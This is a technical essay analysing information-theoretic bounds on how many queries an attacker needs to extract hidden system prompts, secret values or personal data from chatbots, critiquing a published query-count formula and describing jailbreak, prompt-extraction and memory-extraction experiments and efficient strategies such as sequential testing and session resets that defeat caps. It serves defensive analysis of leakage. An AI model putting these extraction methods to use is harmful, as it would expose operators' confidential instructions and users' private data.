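*Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) applies the T × C bound to conversations with a company's assistant. The bound holds there only if C covers every state the conversation can reach, including any stored randomness like the coin R. C must also cover refusals, since an attacker may learn whether the model has the information from whether it replies "I cannot provide that information" or "I'm sorry, I don't know." The paper treats a detector that catches revealing questions as a limit on capacity, because the detector forces the attacker to ask a series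 of safer questions that each yield less. Kaneko and Baldwin's bound on how many questions an attack needs depends on the leakage per question, so it involves the same choice between leakage at the prior and capacity.

Zhu and colleagues explain that a defender who plans for every possible belief and controls leakage by adding noise must add enough to protect against the worst belief at every step, even when the system's outputs hardly depend on the secret. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) lists three alternatives from earlier work on the same privacy standard: fixing the questions in advance, using a fresh secret for every answer, or accepting a bound that grows with the square of the number of answers.

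Drawing a new secret for every answer makes the leakage easy to add up, but it usually changes the problem. Suppose the secret is which half of a pool of records trained a model, and an attacker wants to know whether one person's record was ever used. If the half stays fixed, the chance that it includes the record is 50% before the attacker asks anything. If the operator drew a new half for every answer, the chance that at least one draw included the record would soon approach 100%, and the attacker would hardly need the answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the secret fixed and adapt the noise to the conversation so far. A later section describes their method.

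### How much adaptivity is worth

In *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries*, Boreale and Pampaloni (2015) compare adaptive attackers with attackers who fix their questions in advance. They assume a stateless system, which answers each question independently of the earlier ones. A chatbot that starts a new session for every question is an example.

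In one of their examples, someone writes a secret bit on a piece of paper and puts it in one of N envelopes. Every other envelope contains a note saying which one holds the bit. An adaptive attacker opens any envelope, follows the note if there is one, and has the bit after at most two tries. With 100 envelopes and a random hiding place, an attacker who commits to two envelopes in advance finds the bit only 2% of the time, so the leakage about the bit is 0.02 bits instead of 1. To be certain of success, this attacker has to list all 100. (Boreale and Pampaloni put the number at N − 1, but the one envelope left out may be the one that holds the bit.)

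They also prove a limit on how much an attacker gains by adapting. If an adaptive plan lasts l questions and draws on h different questions across all its branches, a fixed list that asks each of the h questions l times leaks at least as much. In a stateless system the order of the questions makes no difference, so the list contains every conversation that the adaptive attacker could have had. If the system is also deterministic, repeating a question reveals nothing new, so asking each of the h questions once is enough.

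Suppose an attacker wants to find one patient among ten in a hospital table, and can ask the hospital for the patient's postcode, age and discharge date. Finding the patient takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits. One adaptive plan with two questions yields 2.45 bits, while asking all three questions in a fixed order yields 2.92. A defender can measure most of the leakage from such a database by testing it against fixed lists of questions.

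The limit is much less reassuring for a chatbot. A plan of 20 yes-or-no questions, each depending on all the earlier answers, can draw on about a million different questions, so the equivalent fixed list may be a million questions long. Boreale and Pampaloni also show that even a single question can be hard to assess. If the system is given as a compact logical formula, deciding whether any question leaks anything is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Their proof uses a system that reveals its secret bit only in response to questions that satisfy some logical formula, so finding a revealing question is as hard as solving the formula. A chatbot that reveals its instructions only in response to some unknown phrase presents a similar problem.

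Given unlimited questions, an attacker who adapts each question to earlier answers ends up with the same information as one who fixes the questions in advance. Both can distinguish two values of the secret if and only if some question has different answer probabilities under the two values. A stateless chatbot whose answers match a secret bit 51% of the time therefore eventually reveals the bit completely. Reducing the leakage per answer only delays this, unless the leakage reaches zero or the defender limits the number of questions.

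### Secrets that arise during the conversation

The analysis so far assumes that the secret is fixed before the first question. In many conversations, though, the secret changes as the user makes private decisions, some of them in response to what the system has just said. Information theorists call it feedback when a later input depends on earlier outputs. A system has memory if an output depends on earlier inputs or outputs as well as the current input.

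Mário Alvim's thesis, *Formal approaches to information hiding*, uses an example to show why a system with feedback is not an ordinary channel. A website offers a cheap or an expensive product with equal probability, and someone buys it. The offer is public, but whether the buyer is rich or poor is secret. At first, the buyer is poor for 2/3 of cheap offers and 1/3 of expensive ones. Poor buyers then become more careful, and their share of expensive purchases falls to 1/6. The table gives the probability of each offer for each type of buyer.

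| Buyer | Cheap offer, at first | Expensive offer, at first | Cheap offer, later | Expensive offer, later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rich | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Every number in the table has changed even though the website is the same. A channel's table is supposed to describe only the system, and capacity has no meaning if the table changes with the prior.

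The thesis repairs the model by changing the input from the user's individual decisions to a "reaction function", a plan for what the user would do after every possible output. This plan can then be drawn at the start like any other secret.

Alvim, Miguel Andrés and Catuscia Palamidessi also proposed a different measure of leakage for these systems. They argued that mutual information counts too much, because it includes the influence of the system's outputs on the user's later decisions. Their alternative is directed information, which the information theorist James Massey introduced in 1990. For secrets S₁ to S_T and observable outputs O₁ to O_T, it is

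I(S → O) = Σ over t of I(S₁, …, S_t ; O_t | O₁, …, O_{t−1})

Mutual information has the same form as directed information, except that every term contains all the secrets up to S_T, including those that didn't yet exist when output O_t appeared. *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (Andrés, 2011) describes directed information as mutual information minus the dependence of each new input on earlier outputs. Without feedback, the two measures are equal, so both give the same result for hidden instructions that stay fixed throughout a conversation.

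Directed information can be zero when mutual information is not. Suppose that on each of two days, a user privately buys one of two medicines, and an assistant then recommends one of them by tossing a coin. Call the purchases S₁ and S₂ and the recommendations O₁ and O₂. The first purchase is random, and the second is whatever the assistant recommended on the first day, so S₂ = O₁. The directed information is I(S₁;O₁) + I(S₁,S₂;O₂|O₁) = 0 + 0, because each coin toss is independent of the purchases made before it. The mutual information is 1 bit, because the first recommendation determines the second purchase.

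Someone who reads the recommendations learns what the user bought on the second day, so a defender who wants to protect the user's privacy should count the full bit. Alvim and his co-authors would say that the assistant leaks nothing, and it's true that no change in how it handles information about purchases would help. According to the thesis, an attacker's knowledge of how users react to outputs shouldn't count as leakage because the attacker has it in advance. But even an attacker who knows that the user follows recommendations doesn't learn the purchase until they see the recommendation. Directed information is better suited to deciding whether the system's own behaviour responds to the secret.

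The thesis applies directed information to an auction between two anonymous bidders, in which a seller announces each price increase. When the seller doesn't know who made the last bid, the directed information is only slightly above zero, because the end of the auction reveals that nobody bid. The mutual information is higher because the bidders react to the prices. When a corrupt seller knows who the bidders are and raises the price by less after one bidder's bids than after the other's, the directed information is well above zero.

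Mestel considers the whole approach of limited practical value, because directed information, like mutual information, can understate the chance of guessing a secret outright.

### Why leakage over time is either logarithmic or linear

In Mestel's own treatment, both sides act throughout. Alice holds the secret and Bob is the attacker. Each has a strategy, which is a rule that gives their next action based on everything they have seen so far. A long conversation can then be treated as a single use of a channel, where Alice's strategy is the secret input, Bob picks his own strategy, and the output is the transcript Bob sees. Bob gains nothing by acting at random, since he could make all his random choices in advance and then follow the best of the resulting fixed strategies.

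The maximal leakage of a deterministic system is the logarithm of the largest number of different transcripts that any single strategy for Bob can produce as Alice's behaviour varies. Mestel applies this to systems with a finite number of internal states and asks how this leakage grows with the number of steps n.

A relay that passes one bit from Alice to Bob at every step allows 2ⁿ transcripts over n steps, so it leaks n bits. A scheduler that lets Alice interrupt Bob's use of a shared resource only once leaks far less. She can choose only when to start and when to stop, which allows about n²/2 transcripts. After 1,000 steps, the relay has leaked 1,000 bits and the scheduler about 19. After a million steps, the relay has leaked a million bits and the scheduler about 39.

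Mestel proves that the total leakage of any deterministic finite-state system either grows in proportion to n or is at most a multiple of log n. An algorithm can tell which in time polynomial in the size of the system's description. In the logarithmic case it also finds the multiple, which is 2 for the scheduler. The proof relies on a result about sets of strings from a companion paper, *Widths of regular and context-free languages* (Mestel, 2017). Roughly, if the system can keep returning to a state in which Alice has a choice that Bob can see, she can send another bit on each return, so leakage is linear. If each visible choice can be made only once, only the timing of a few events can vary, so leakage is logarithmic.

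Mestel describes linear leakage as dangerous and logarithmic leakage as safe, because logarithmic leakage speeds up the search for a cryptographic key by at most a polynomial factor. This argument holds only for long secrets. The scheduler, for example, allows 105 combinations of start and stop times within 15 steps, which is enough to convey a two-digit number.

### What carries over to chat sessions

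An attacker's plan for a conversation with a chatbot is a strategy in the same sense, whether a person or another model carries it out, and the transcript is the output. A defender can therefore ignore attackers who choose their questions at random, even when the chatbot samples its answers.

The logarithmic-or-linear result is less useful for the language model itself. A model that always picks its most probable token and reads a limited amount of text is technically a deterministic finite-state system. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a context window of the same length, the number of possible states has half a million digits, so an algorithm that takes time polynomial in the number of states could not finish in practice. Most chatbots also sample their answers, and Mestel leaves probabilistic systems as an open problem. A defender could still use the theorem to get an upper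 limit on leakage by assuming that Alice controls every random choice. For a chatbot that writes free text, that limit will almost always be linear, because it could relay a message word by word.

The result is more useful for the simple programs that companies put around a model. One example is a gateway that passes or blocks each answer by a fixed rule involving a hidden two-digit number, where the answers themselves carry no information about the number. If the first block ends the session, only the timing of the block can vary, so a thousand questions allow 1,001 transcripts and leak at most about 10 bits. If the session continues after a block, a thousand questions can leak up to 1,000 bits about a long secret. An attacker who can freely choose what triggers a block needs up to 99 questions to find the two-digit number if the first block ends the session, but no more than 7 if the session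 continues.

This protection disappears if the attacker can start a new session with the same number behind the gateway. Each new session restores the opportunity that the last block used up, so the attacker again needs 7 questions. The defender therefore has to analyse everything one person can do across all sessions.

Memory that grows without limit, such as notes that an assistant saves between sessions, also falls outside the theorem. Mestel's companion paper covers context-free languages, which correspond to machines that can store an unlimited stack of notes but read only the top one. For these languages, the underlying growth is still either polynomial or exponential, but no algorithm can always determine which.

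Mestel's theorem covers only two parties, so systems in which several AI agents pass messages to one another are also an open case. In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran teams of language-model agents on ordinary tasks with no attacker and recorded when protected information reached an agent that was not supposed to have it. In conversations of up to 20 turns, disclosure increased with length, but 62.2% of first disclosures occurred in turns 1 to 3.

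Early turns would account for most first disclosures even if the risk never changed, because a secret can be disclosed for the first time only once. This pattern therefore doesn't by itself show that later turns are safer. Among conversations that eventually disclose something, a constant chance of about 28% per turn would put the same share of first disclosures in the first three turns.

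## How many questions an attack needs

If no answer can leak more than a certain number of bits, a secret ought to take some minimum number of questions to extract, and a defender who knew that minimum could cap questions below it. Kaneko and Baldwin offer a formula for it. They claim that an attacker who wants to be wrong about a target with probability at most ε needs at least

N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I

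questions, where I is the number of bits one answer leaks about the target. At 0.1 bits per answer and a 1% error rate, this gives 67 questions. Halving the leakage doubles that number, and so does cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01%.

The paper was a Spotlight at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. *How many queries does it take to break an AI?* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the university where both researchers work, presents the formula as a limit on any attacker, including one who learns from earlier replies. But the formula is wrong as a minimum for yes/no secrets, where attackers can easily succeed with fewer questions. For long secrets, it is a valid minimum but far below the number of questions attackers actually need.

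### The proof and where it breaks

Call the target T and the answers Z₁ to Z_N. The proof has four steps.

1. Fano's inequality limits how well anyone can guess T from the answers. Imagine that you have the attacker's guess and want to write down the true value of a yes/no target. One note, saying whether the guess is right, is enough. The note can't carry less information than the uncertainty that remains after the answers, so h(P) ≥ H(T) − I(Z₁, …, Z_N; T). Here P is the probability of a wrong guess, and h(P) = −P log₂ P − (1−P) log₂(1−P) is the entropy of being right or wrong.
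2. By the chain rule, N answers leak at most N × I bits. (For an adaptive attacker, I has to be the capacity of the question. Kaneko and Baldwin use the leakage at the prior, which fails in the access-code example of the previous section.)
3. If P is at most ε, then h(P) is less than log₂(1/ε). This is true for any ε below one half.
4. "Hence" N × I ≥ log₂(1/ε).

The fourth step does not follow from the first three. Together, they give H(T) − N × I < log₂(1/ε), which rearranges to N × I > H(T) − log₂(1/ε), with the logarithm subtracted. For an evenly balanced yes/no target and a 1% error rate, the right-hand side is 1 − 6.64 = −5.64, so the inequality holds even for an attacker who asks nothing.

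A counterexample shows that the theorem's conclusion is false, not just badly argued. Suppose a chatbot holds a secret bit and states it truthfully when asked. This chatbot meets every assumption in the theorem. Its answer leaks 1 bit, and the attacker is never wrong after one question. The theorem would require 7 questions for a 1% error rate and 20 for one in a million.

The formula also fails when answers are noisy. The chatbot whose answers match the secret bit 60% of the time leaks 0.029 bits per answer, given an even prior and a fresh sample for every answer. The formula therefore gives 6.64/0.029 ≈ 229 questions for a 1% error rate. But an attacker who repeats one question and goes with the majority answer can reach that error rate with 133 questions. The majority is wrong 1.03% of the time after 131 answers and 0.98% of the time after 133.

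An attacker who can stop at any time does better still. Each answer that leans towards 1 multiplies the odds on 1 by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each answer the other way divides them by 1.5. The attacker keeps asking until one side leads by 12 answers. The odds are then 1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1, an error rate of 0.76%. (A lead of 11 leaves an error rate of 1.14%.) The correct side's lead grows by 0.2 per answer on average, and the exact expected number of questions is 12 × (1 − 2 × 0.0076)/0.2 ≈ 59. Some runs last much longer, so a cap on questions hurts this attacker more than one would expect from the average.

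The table repeats the calculation for other channels, always with a 1% error rate.

| Answer matches the secret | Leakage per answer | Claimed minimum | Majority vote | Stopping when sure (average) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 51% | 0.00029 bits | 23,000 | 13,500 | 5,600 |
| 60% | 0.029 bits | 229 | 133 | 59 |
| 70% | 0.119 bits | 56 | 31 | 15 |
| 90% | 0.531 bits | 13 | 5 | 3.7 |
| 100% | 1 bit | 7 | 1 | 1 |

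The strategy in the last column is a sequential probability ratio test. Kaneko and Baldwin use the same test in a second theorem, which is meant to show that an attacker can reach their minimum but not beat it. In their argument, they equate mutual information with the average of two Kullback-Leibler divergences. The Kullback-Leibler divergence D(P‖Q) = Σ P log₂(P/Q) measures how fast evidence accumulates for P over Q when P is the true distribution. For the 60% channel it is 0.117 bits in either direction, four times the mutual information. The test therefore finishes in about a quarter of the minimum time given by their first theorem.

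The same formula is correct as an upper bound. In *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026) proved that log₂(1/ε)/I independent samples are always enough to tell two distributions apart. Here I is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which equals the mutual information between an evenly balanced bit and one sample. A competent attacker with the 60% channel therefore needs at most 229 questions. If a defender allowed 200 because of Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem, the attacker could learn the bit with an error rate of about 0.2%.

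### Why the number still scales as 1/I

In the first three rows of the table, the ratio between the claimed minimum and the number of questions a majority vote needs is nearly the same. From 70% to 60%, leakage falls by a factor of 4.1 and the number of questions for a majority vote grows by a factor of 4.3. From 60% to 51%, both factors are about 100. The inverse law is therefore a good approximation for weak leaks, even though its constant does not give a true minimum.

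When the attacker's accuracy from one answer is near 50%, the information leaked per answer, I, grows with the square of δ, the attacker's edge over chance. The random error in the share of answers favouring one side shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of questions. This error has to fall well below δ before the majority is reliable, so the N required grows as 1/δ², and the product of N and I stays roughly constant. The approximation fails for strong leaks, where a single answer can be nearly enough to decide between the two sides.

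*The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) gives the general result. With an even prior and moderately similar distributions P and Q, distinguishing them with error probability ε takes log(1/ε)/h² samples, up to constant factors, where h² = 1 − Σ √(PQ) is the Hellinger divergence. For the 60% channel, h² is 0.0202 and the mutual information is 0.0201 nats, and the two stay close whenever the leak is weak.

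Kaneko and Baldwin also describe a sharp transition that their formula does not contain. They say an attack needs about 1/ε questions when answers leak almost nothing (their abstract calls this regime quadratic) and log(1/ε) once answers leak a little. In their formula, the number of questions N rises smoothly as the leakage I falls. At I = 0, an attacker trying to infer a secret never does better than a blind guess, however many questions they ask.

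The number of questions an attacker needs also depends on how they combine the answers. Suppose a chatbot states its secret bit in one answer out of a hundred and otherwise reveals nothing, so it leaks 0.01 bits per answer. An attacker who waits for the answer that states the bit needs 390 questions for a 1% error rate. One who guesses after every answer and takes the majority needs about 54,000, because nearly all the guesses are random. Richter and colleagues prove that if each answer leaks I bits, a number of questions proportional to 1/I² is enough for the majority method, compared with 1/I for an attacker who weighs each answer by its strength. A low success rate for a majority-vote attack is therefore poor evidence that a system is safe.

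### Minimums that do hold for yes/no secrets

Fano's inequality shows that an attack needs at least (1 − h(ε))/C questions to learn an evenly balanced bit with error rate ε, where C is the channel's capacity. For the 60% channel and a 1% error rate, this minimum is 32 questions, but a majority vote needs 133. The bound gets looser as ε shrinks, because its numerator can never exceed 1 while the number of questions needed keeps growing.

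A better bound for a fixed number of questions uses the overlap between the two answer distributions, B = Σ √(PQ). After N independent answers the overlap is Bᴺ, and no method of guessing has an error rate below B²ᴺ/4. For the 60% channel, B² is 0.96, so a 1% error rate takes at least 79 questions. For very small error rates, the exact rate at which the error falls is the Chernoff information C, the largest value of −ln Σ P^γ Q^(1−γ) over γ between 0 and 1. Pensia and colleagues state that the error falls as e^(−NC), apart from factors that matter less and less as N grows. For the 60% channel, C is 0.0204 per answer.

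If the attacker can stop when sure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence is the right quantity. Each answer adds at most D, on average, to the logarithm of the odds in favour of the true value. The attacker's verdict is a processed version of the answers, so it cannot separate the two values better than the answers themselves do. A verdict with an error rate of ε under either value requires

average N ≥ (1 − 2ε) log₂((1−ε)/ε) / D

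For the 60% channel, the bound is 0.98 × 6.63/0.117 ≈ 55.5 questions, so the test that averages 59 is close to the best possible. The bound also holds for an attacker who chooses each question based on earlier answers, as long as D is the largest divergence, in either direction, for any available question.

D is infinite if some answer is possible under one value and impossible under the other. The minimum then falls to zero, which is correct because one lucky answer can identify the value. Kaneko and Baldwin avoid this case by assuming that a language model gives every token some probability whatever the target. But they later vary nucleus sampling, which breaks the assumption by discarding improbable tokens.

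Their theorem is also stated for any prior, but its errors are much larger when the prior is uneven. An example from Pensia and colleagues adapts easily to a chatbot with two possible versions of its hidden instructions. One version makes the chatbot use a telltale phrase in 5% of answers, and the other never does. An attacker wants an overall error rate of 0.1%.

If the telltale version has a prior probability of 1%, the attacker starts with a 1% error rate by guessing the silent version. Forty-five answers without the phrase reduce that to 0.1%. If the telltale version has a prior of 99%, reaching the same error rate takes 135 answers, because the attacker can identify the rare silent version only from the absence of the phrase. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives about 3,000 answers for the first case and 13,500 for the second.

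Dividing the initial uncertainty by the leakage per answer gives 24 and 110, which are much closer to the true values. Pensia and colleagues prove that this ratio is correct up to a constant factor when the attacker wants an error rate between a hundredth and a quarter of that of blind guessing. For much smaller error rates, the ratio is too low, and the attacker's progress again depends on the Hellinger divergence.

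### Long secrets

A hidden prompt can take an enormous number of values. Fano's inequality works much better here, because it counts how much the attacker has to learn. In the argument with the notes, a wrong guess now requires a second note to say which of the K possible values is the right one. The first note carries at most 1 bit and the second at most log₂ K bits, and the second is needed only with probability ε. If all K values are equally likely, the attacker must therefore have learned at least (1−ε) log₂ K − 1 bits, so

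N ≥ ((1−ε) log₂ K − 1) / C

Suppose a hidden prompt has 1,000 bits of uncertainty and each question can reveal at most 0.5 bits. Recovering the prompt with a 1% error rate then takes at least (990 − 1)/0.5 = 1,978 questions. Kaneko and Baldwin's formula gives 14, but 14 questions can reveal at most 7 of the 1,000 bits.

The paper derives nearly the right inequality, then replaces its numerator with log₂(1/ε). For a long secret, the resulting bound is still valid because the new numerator is smaller, but it loses almost all of its strength. The paper describes the result as tight for every kind of target, but for a 1,000-bit prompt it is too low by a factor of about 150.

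Fano's inequality still gives a bound when the attacker chooses each question based on earlier answers, provided the limit on what each answer leaks holds after every possible history. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves a version of this result in which the leakage of each answer is at most the largest Kullback-Leibler divergence between the answer distributions for any two values of the secret, given the conversation so far.

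A cruder limit can be calculated without probabilities. *Re-Search* (2026) shows that T answers drawn from a set A carry at most T × log₂|A| bits about a hidden solution, even if the answers are noisy and the questions adaptive. An attacker would therefore need at least 989 questions to extract the 1,000-bit prompt from a service that replies only yes or no. The limit is nearly useless for free text, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single 61-token reply can hold the entire prompt.

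*Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi, 2022) uses variants of the same inequality to derive an upper limit on how well an attacker can reconstruct a training record. The limit applies to learning algorithms that satisfy Rényi differential privacy, a relative of the standard described earlier.

An attack's success rate also gives a lower bound on how much information leaked. Fairoze and colleagues used an adaptive attack to recover a random four-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 in 82% of cases. A four-digit number contains 13.3 bits, so the answers must have leaked at least 0.82 × 13.3 − 1 ≈ 9.9 bits in total. Adaptivity helped considerably here, since a fixed set of prompts recovered only 44% of the numbers. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the adaptive attack did worse than fixed prompts, recovering 23% of the numbers compared with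 44%.

Fano's inequality gives a minimum number of questions, but it doesn't show whether an attacker can get near that minimum. In *What Response Marginals Miss*, Hwang and Seok (2026) built two puzzles that leak the same amount of information per question at the start but take very different numbers of questions to solve. The puzzles involve an image classifier with a backdoor, meaning that a hidden trigger pattern makes it output a label someone else chose. An inspector knows a list of H possible classifiers and has to find a working trigger by querying the one they are given.

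In the first puzzle, each well-chosen question reveals a different binary digit of the classifier's position on the list, so log₂(2H/3) questions are enough. In the second, the first answer narrows the list just as much, but later answers mostly repeat the same information. In the worst case, each later answer eliminates only one candidate, and the inspector needs H/3 − 1 questions. With H = 48 possible classifiers, the first puzzle takes 5 questions and the second takes 15, and Hwang and Seok reproduced both results with trained image classifiers. With about 1.6 million, the puzzles would take 20 and 524,287 questions. A formula that uses only the initial leakage per question gives the same result for both puzzles.

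### The experiments on language models

Kaneko and Baldwin tested their formula on seven models: GPT-4o mini (labelled GPT-4 in the paper), DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models. They tried three kinds of attack:

- extracting a hidden system prompt
- jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce harmful text it would normally refuse to write
- "relearning", or recovering an article that they had made the model forget

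The first and third counted as successful when the recovered text was at least 80% similar to the original by a standard overlap score. A jailbreak counted as successful when OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged the reply as harmful.

The researchers let the attacker see the answer alone, the answer with token probabilities, the answer with the model's reasoning, or all three. Fixed attacks reworded a request until something worked. Adaptive attacks revised the request based on what the model returned, including the probabilities or reasoning when these were visible. No attack could use more than 2,000 questions. For each setting, the researchers trained neural networks to estimate the mutual information between what the attacker saw and a success flag, then plotted the number of questions against this estimate on logarithmic scales. An inverse law appears on such a plot as a line with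 a slope of −1.

| Model | Slope, adaptive attacks | Slope, fixed attacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | −1.00 | −0.32 |
| OLMo 2 13B | −1.03 | −0.22 |
| OLMo 2 32B | −0.98 | 0.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.98 | 0.11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.97 | 0.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −1.03 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | −1.01 | 0.26 |

Attackers who saw only answers needed about a thousand questions. Those who also saw token probabilities needed about a hundred, and those who saw the full reasoning needed a few dozen. Lowering the sampling temperature, which makes a model's replies less varied, reduced the estimated leakage and raised the number of questions needed, but the slope relating the two stayed near −1.

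The drop from a thousand questions to a few dozen is the most useful result for anyone running such a service, and it doesn't depend on the theorem. However, the models tested are now old, and the cap of 2,000 questions makes the thousand-question figure less certain because attacks that would have needed more were counted only as failures. The paper also averages slopes over three kinds of attack for every model, although it describes testing GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1 only against jailbreaks.

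No adaptive attack needed fewer questions than Kaneko and Baldwin's formula allows, which they take as confirmation of the formula. But an attacker with the 60% channel would need fewer questions than the formula allows just by taking a majority vote. If real attacks don't, they are either less efficient than a majority vote or doing something other than inferring a secret.

### What the jailbreak slope measures

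A person who jailbreaks a model wants it to write something and may not be trying to learn a hidden fact. In Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem, the target T exists before the conversation and influences every reply. In the jailbreak experiment, T is instead the success flag, which the moderation classifier computes from the reply. The reply is part of what the attacker observes.

This suggests a different explanation for the slopes. Anyone who has the reply can run the same classifier and recover the flag T with certainty. The mutual information is therefore the entropy of the flag, h(p), where p is the chance that one attempt succeeds. It doesn't show how to make the next attempt work.

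If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, keeping the chance of total failure below ε takes about ln(1/ε)/p attempts. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) derives this formula for extracting memorised training text by repeated sampling, where 95% confidence takes about 3/p attempts. The formula has the same form as Kaneko and Baldwin's, with the success rate in place of the leakage. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) distinguishes extraction from inference because each further attempt gives an extraction attack another chance to succeed.

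Success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 3% correspond to an average of 1,000, 100 and 33 attempts, close to the numbers in the experiment. At these rates, the entropy of the flag is 0.011, 0.081 and 0.194 bits. A plot of attempts against entropy therefore slopes downward whether or not anyone has inferred anything.

This explanation doesn't fit perfectly. The line through those three points has a slope of about −1.2, while the measured slopes lie between −0.97 and −1.03. The information estimates are lower bounds and may fall short by different amounts in different settings. That could flatten the line, but there is no particular reason its slope should then be −1.

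The fixed attacks are a bigger difficulty, because they also have a success rate and so should show the same falling line, but they don't. This is possibly because a fixed attack ignores the token probabilities and the reasoning. Revealing these can change the estimated leakage without changing the number of questions, which pulls the slope towards zero. Kaneko and Baldwin note that, for fixed attacks, the results are the same with and without token probabilities. The success rate per attempt in each setting would help decide between the two explanations, but the paper doesn't report it.

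The hidden-prompt experiment has the same problem as the jailbreak one. A hidden prompt is a real secret that exists in advance, but the networks again estimated information about the success flag, not the prompt. Because the flag carries at most 1 bit, a reply that printed a 1,000-bit prompt word for word would count as leaking no more than 1 bit. These estimates therefore cannot serve as C in Fano's inequality.

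In the October 2025 preprint of the paper, Kaneko and Baldwin assume that each question comes with its own independent pair of observation and target. This assumption fits a success flag, which is new for every reply, but it contradicts a theorem about many answers that all bear on one fixed target. The conference version drops the assumption and leaves the theorem unchanged.

The attack by Fairoze and colleagues is a cleaner test of the theory because its attacker actually infers something. In the attack's general form, the attacker wants to know whether a yes/no fact holds about the text in a model's memory. They first use their own texts to learn how the model replies in each case. They then send k ordinary requests to the real assistant, multiply the probabilities of its replies under each case, and choose the case with the larger product. This is the likelihood test behind the minimums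 for yes/no secrets, and the fact stays the same from one question to the next.

### Later uses of the formula

No one seems to have published a reply to the theorem. The NeurIPS listing for Kaneko and Baldwin has the original abstract, including the claim of a minimum, and no correction. The MBZUAI article mentions limits, such as the approximate estimates of leakage and the side channels that the analysis leaves out. It ends with a more accurate statement than the theorem, that the attacker's progress is at most N × I, which is true if I is the capacity.

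*SPORE* (Cui, Yue and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that gets an AI assistant to reveal a disguised form of personal data in its memory, from which the attacker recovers a short list of candidates. One attempt succeeded in 69% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 70% on Claude Opus 4.6, and five attempts raised those rates to 94% and 80%. The researchers then rearrange Kaneko and Baldwin's inequality and plot the logarithm of the failure rate against the number of questions. They read the slope as the number of bits each question extracts, and report more than 1 bit per question on GPT-5.4, approaching a reference value of 1.5.

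That slope is the success rate per attempt expressed on a logarithmic scale. If every attempt works with probability 65%, each one multiplies the failure rate by 0.35, which gives a slope of log₂(1/0.35), or about 1.5. The slope is not constant, however. The published success rates on GPT-5.4 imply that the first attempt lowers the logarithm of the failure rate by 1.7 and the fifth by only 0.16, presumably because the remaining cases are harder.

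The actual leakage is much larger. Cui and colleagues allow the attacker at most 20 candidates, and their targets include nine-digit social security numbers. If such a number is equally likely to be any of a billion values, a reply that narrows it to 20 leaks more than 25 bits.

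## Measuring leakage when the model can only be queried

All the limits in the previous section depend on how much one answer leaks. For a language model, an auditor can't calculate this from the channel's full table, because the table needs a column for every possible answer, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ answers of 100 tokens. The auditor therefore has to plant secrets, collect answers and estimate the leakage from the sample.

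Filling in the table by counting doesn't work for text. Suppose an auditor collects 1,000 answers, half under each value of a secret bit, and no two answers are the same. Each answer then appears under only one value, so the counts imply a leakage of 1 bit, even if the model ignored the secret. If the auditor instead uses the table to guess the secret behind new answers, none of those answers will be in the table. The guesses will be no better than chance, and the measured leakage will be zero even if every answer revealed the bit.

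### Using a classifier as the attacker

A better approach, used in *F-BLEAU* (Cherubin, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2019), is to guess the secret behind a new output from the most similar outputs in the sample. The share of correct guesses on fresh outputs estimates V′, the attacker's best chance of guessing the secret in one try, and the min-entropy leakage follows from it. If each guess uses a suitable number of similar outputs, the estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows.

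In a simulated system with 100 secrets and 10,000 outputs, the nearest-neighbour method needed 333 samples to come within 5% of the true error rate, while counting needed 35,016. The advantage depends on similar outputs coming from the same secret. When the noise spread the outputs five times as widely, the simplest version of the method needed almost as many samples as counting, about 153,000. In a system built so that neighbouring outputs came from opposite secrets, counting was faster. No method is best for every system, so Cherubin and colleagues run several and keep the one that converges fastest. *Estimating g-Leakage via Machine Learning* (Romanelli and Palamidessi, 2020) extends the approach to other gain functions, using nearest neighbours and neural networks.

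A classifier that works on fresh samples is itself an attack, so its true accuracy cannot exceed the best attacker's, although sampling error can push its measured accuracy higher. Cherubin and colleagues tested their method on response times from the chips in European passports, which had once allowed an eavesdropper to recognise a particular passport. Other researchers had proposed padding the times to prevent this. In two cases where an older tool found no evidence of a remaining leak, the new classifiers were right 51% and 54% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. Cherubin and colleagues take both results as proof that an attack exists. But they had only about 1,000 samples, which gives a standard error of at least 1.6 percentage points, so only the 54% result is fair evidence of a leak.

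### Training a critic to recognise true pairs

Researchers who want to measure mutual information instead of a guessing rate often use variational estimators. These compare true pairs of secret and answer with shuffled pairs, which match each answer with a secret from another run. A neural network called the critic is trained to give true pairs higher scores f(x,y) than shuffled ones. A formula then converts the scores into a lower bound on mutual information.

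MINE (mutual information neural estimation) uses

I(X;Y) ≥ (average of f over true pairs) − ln(average of e^f over shuffled pairs)

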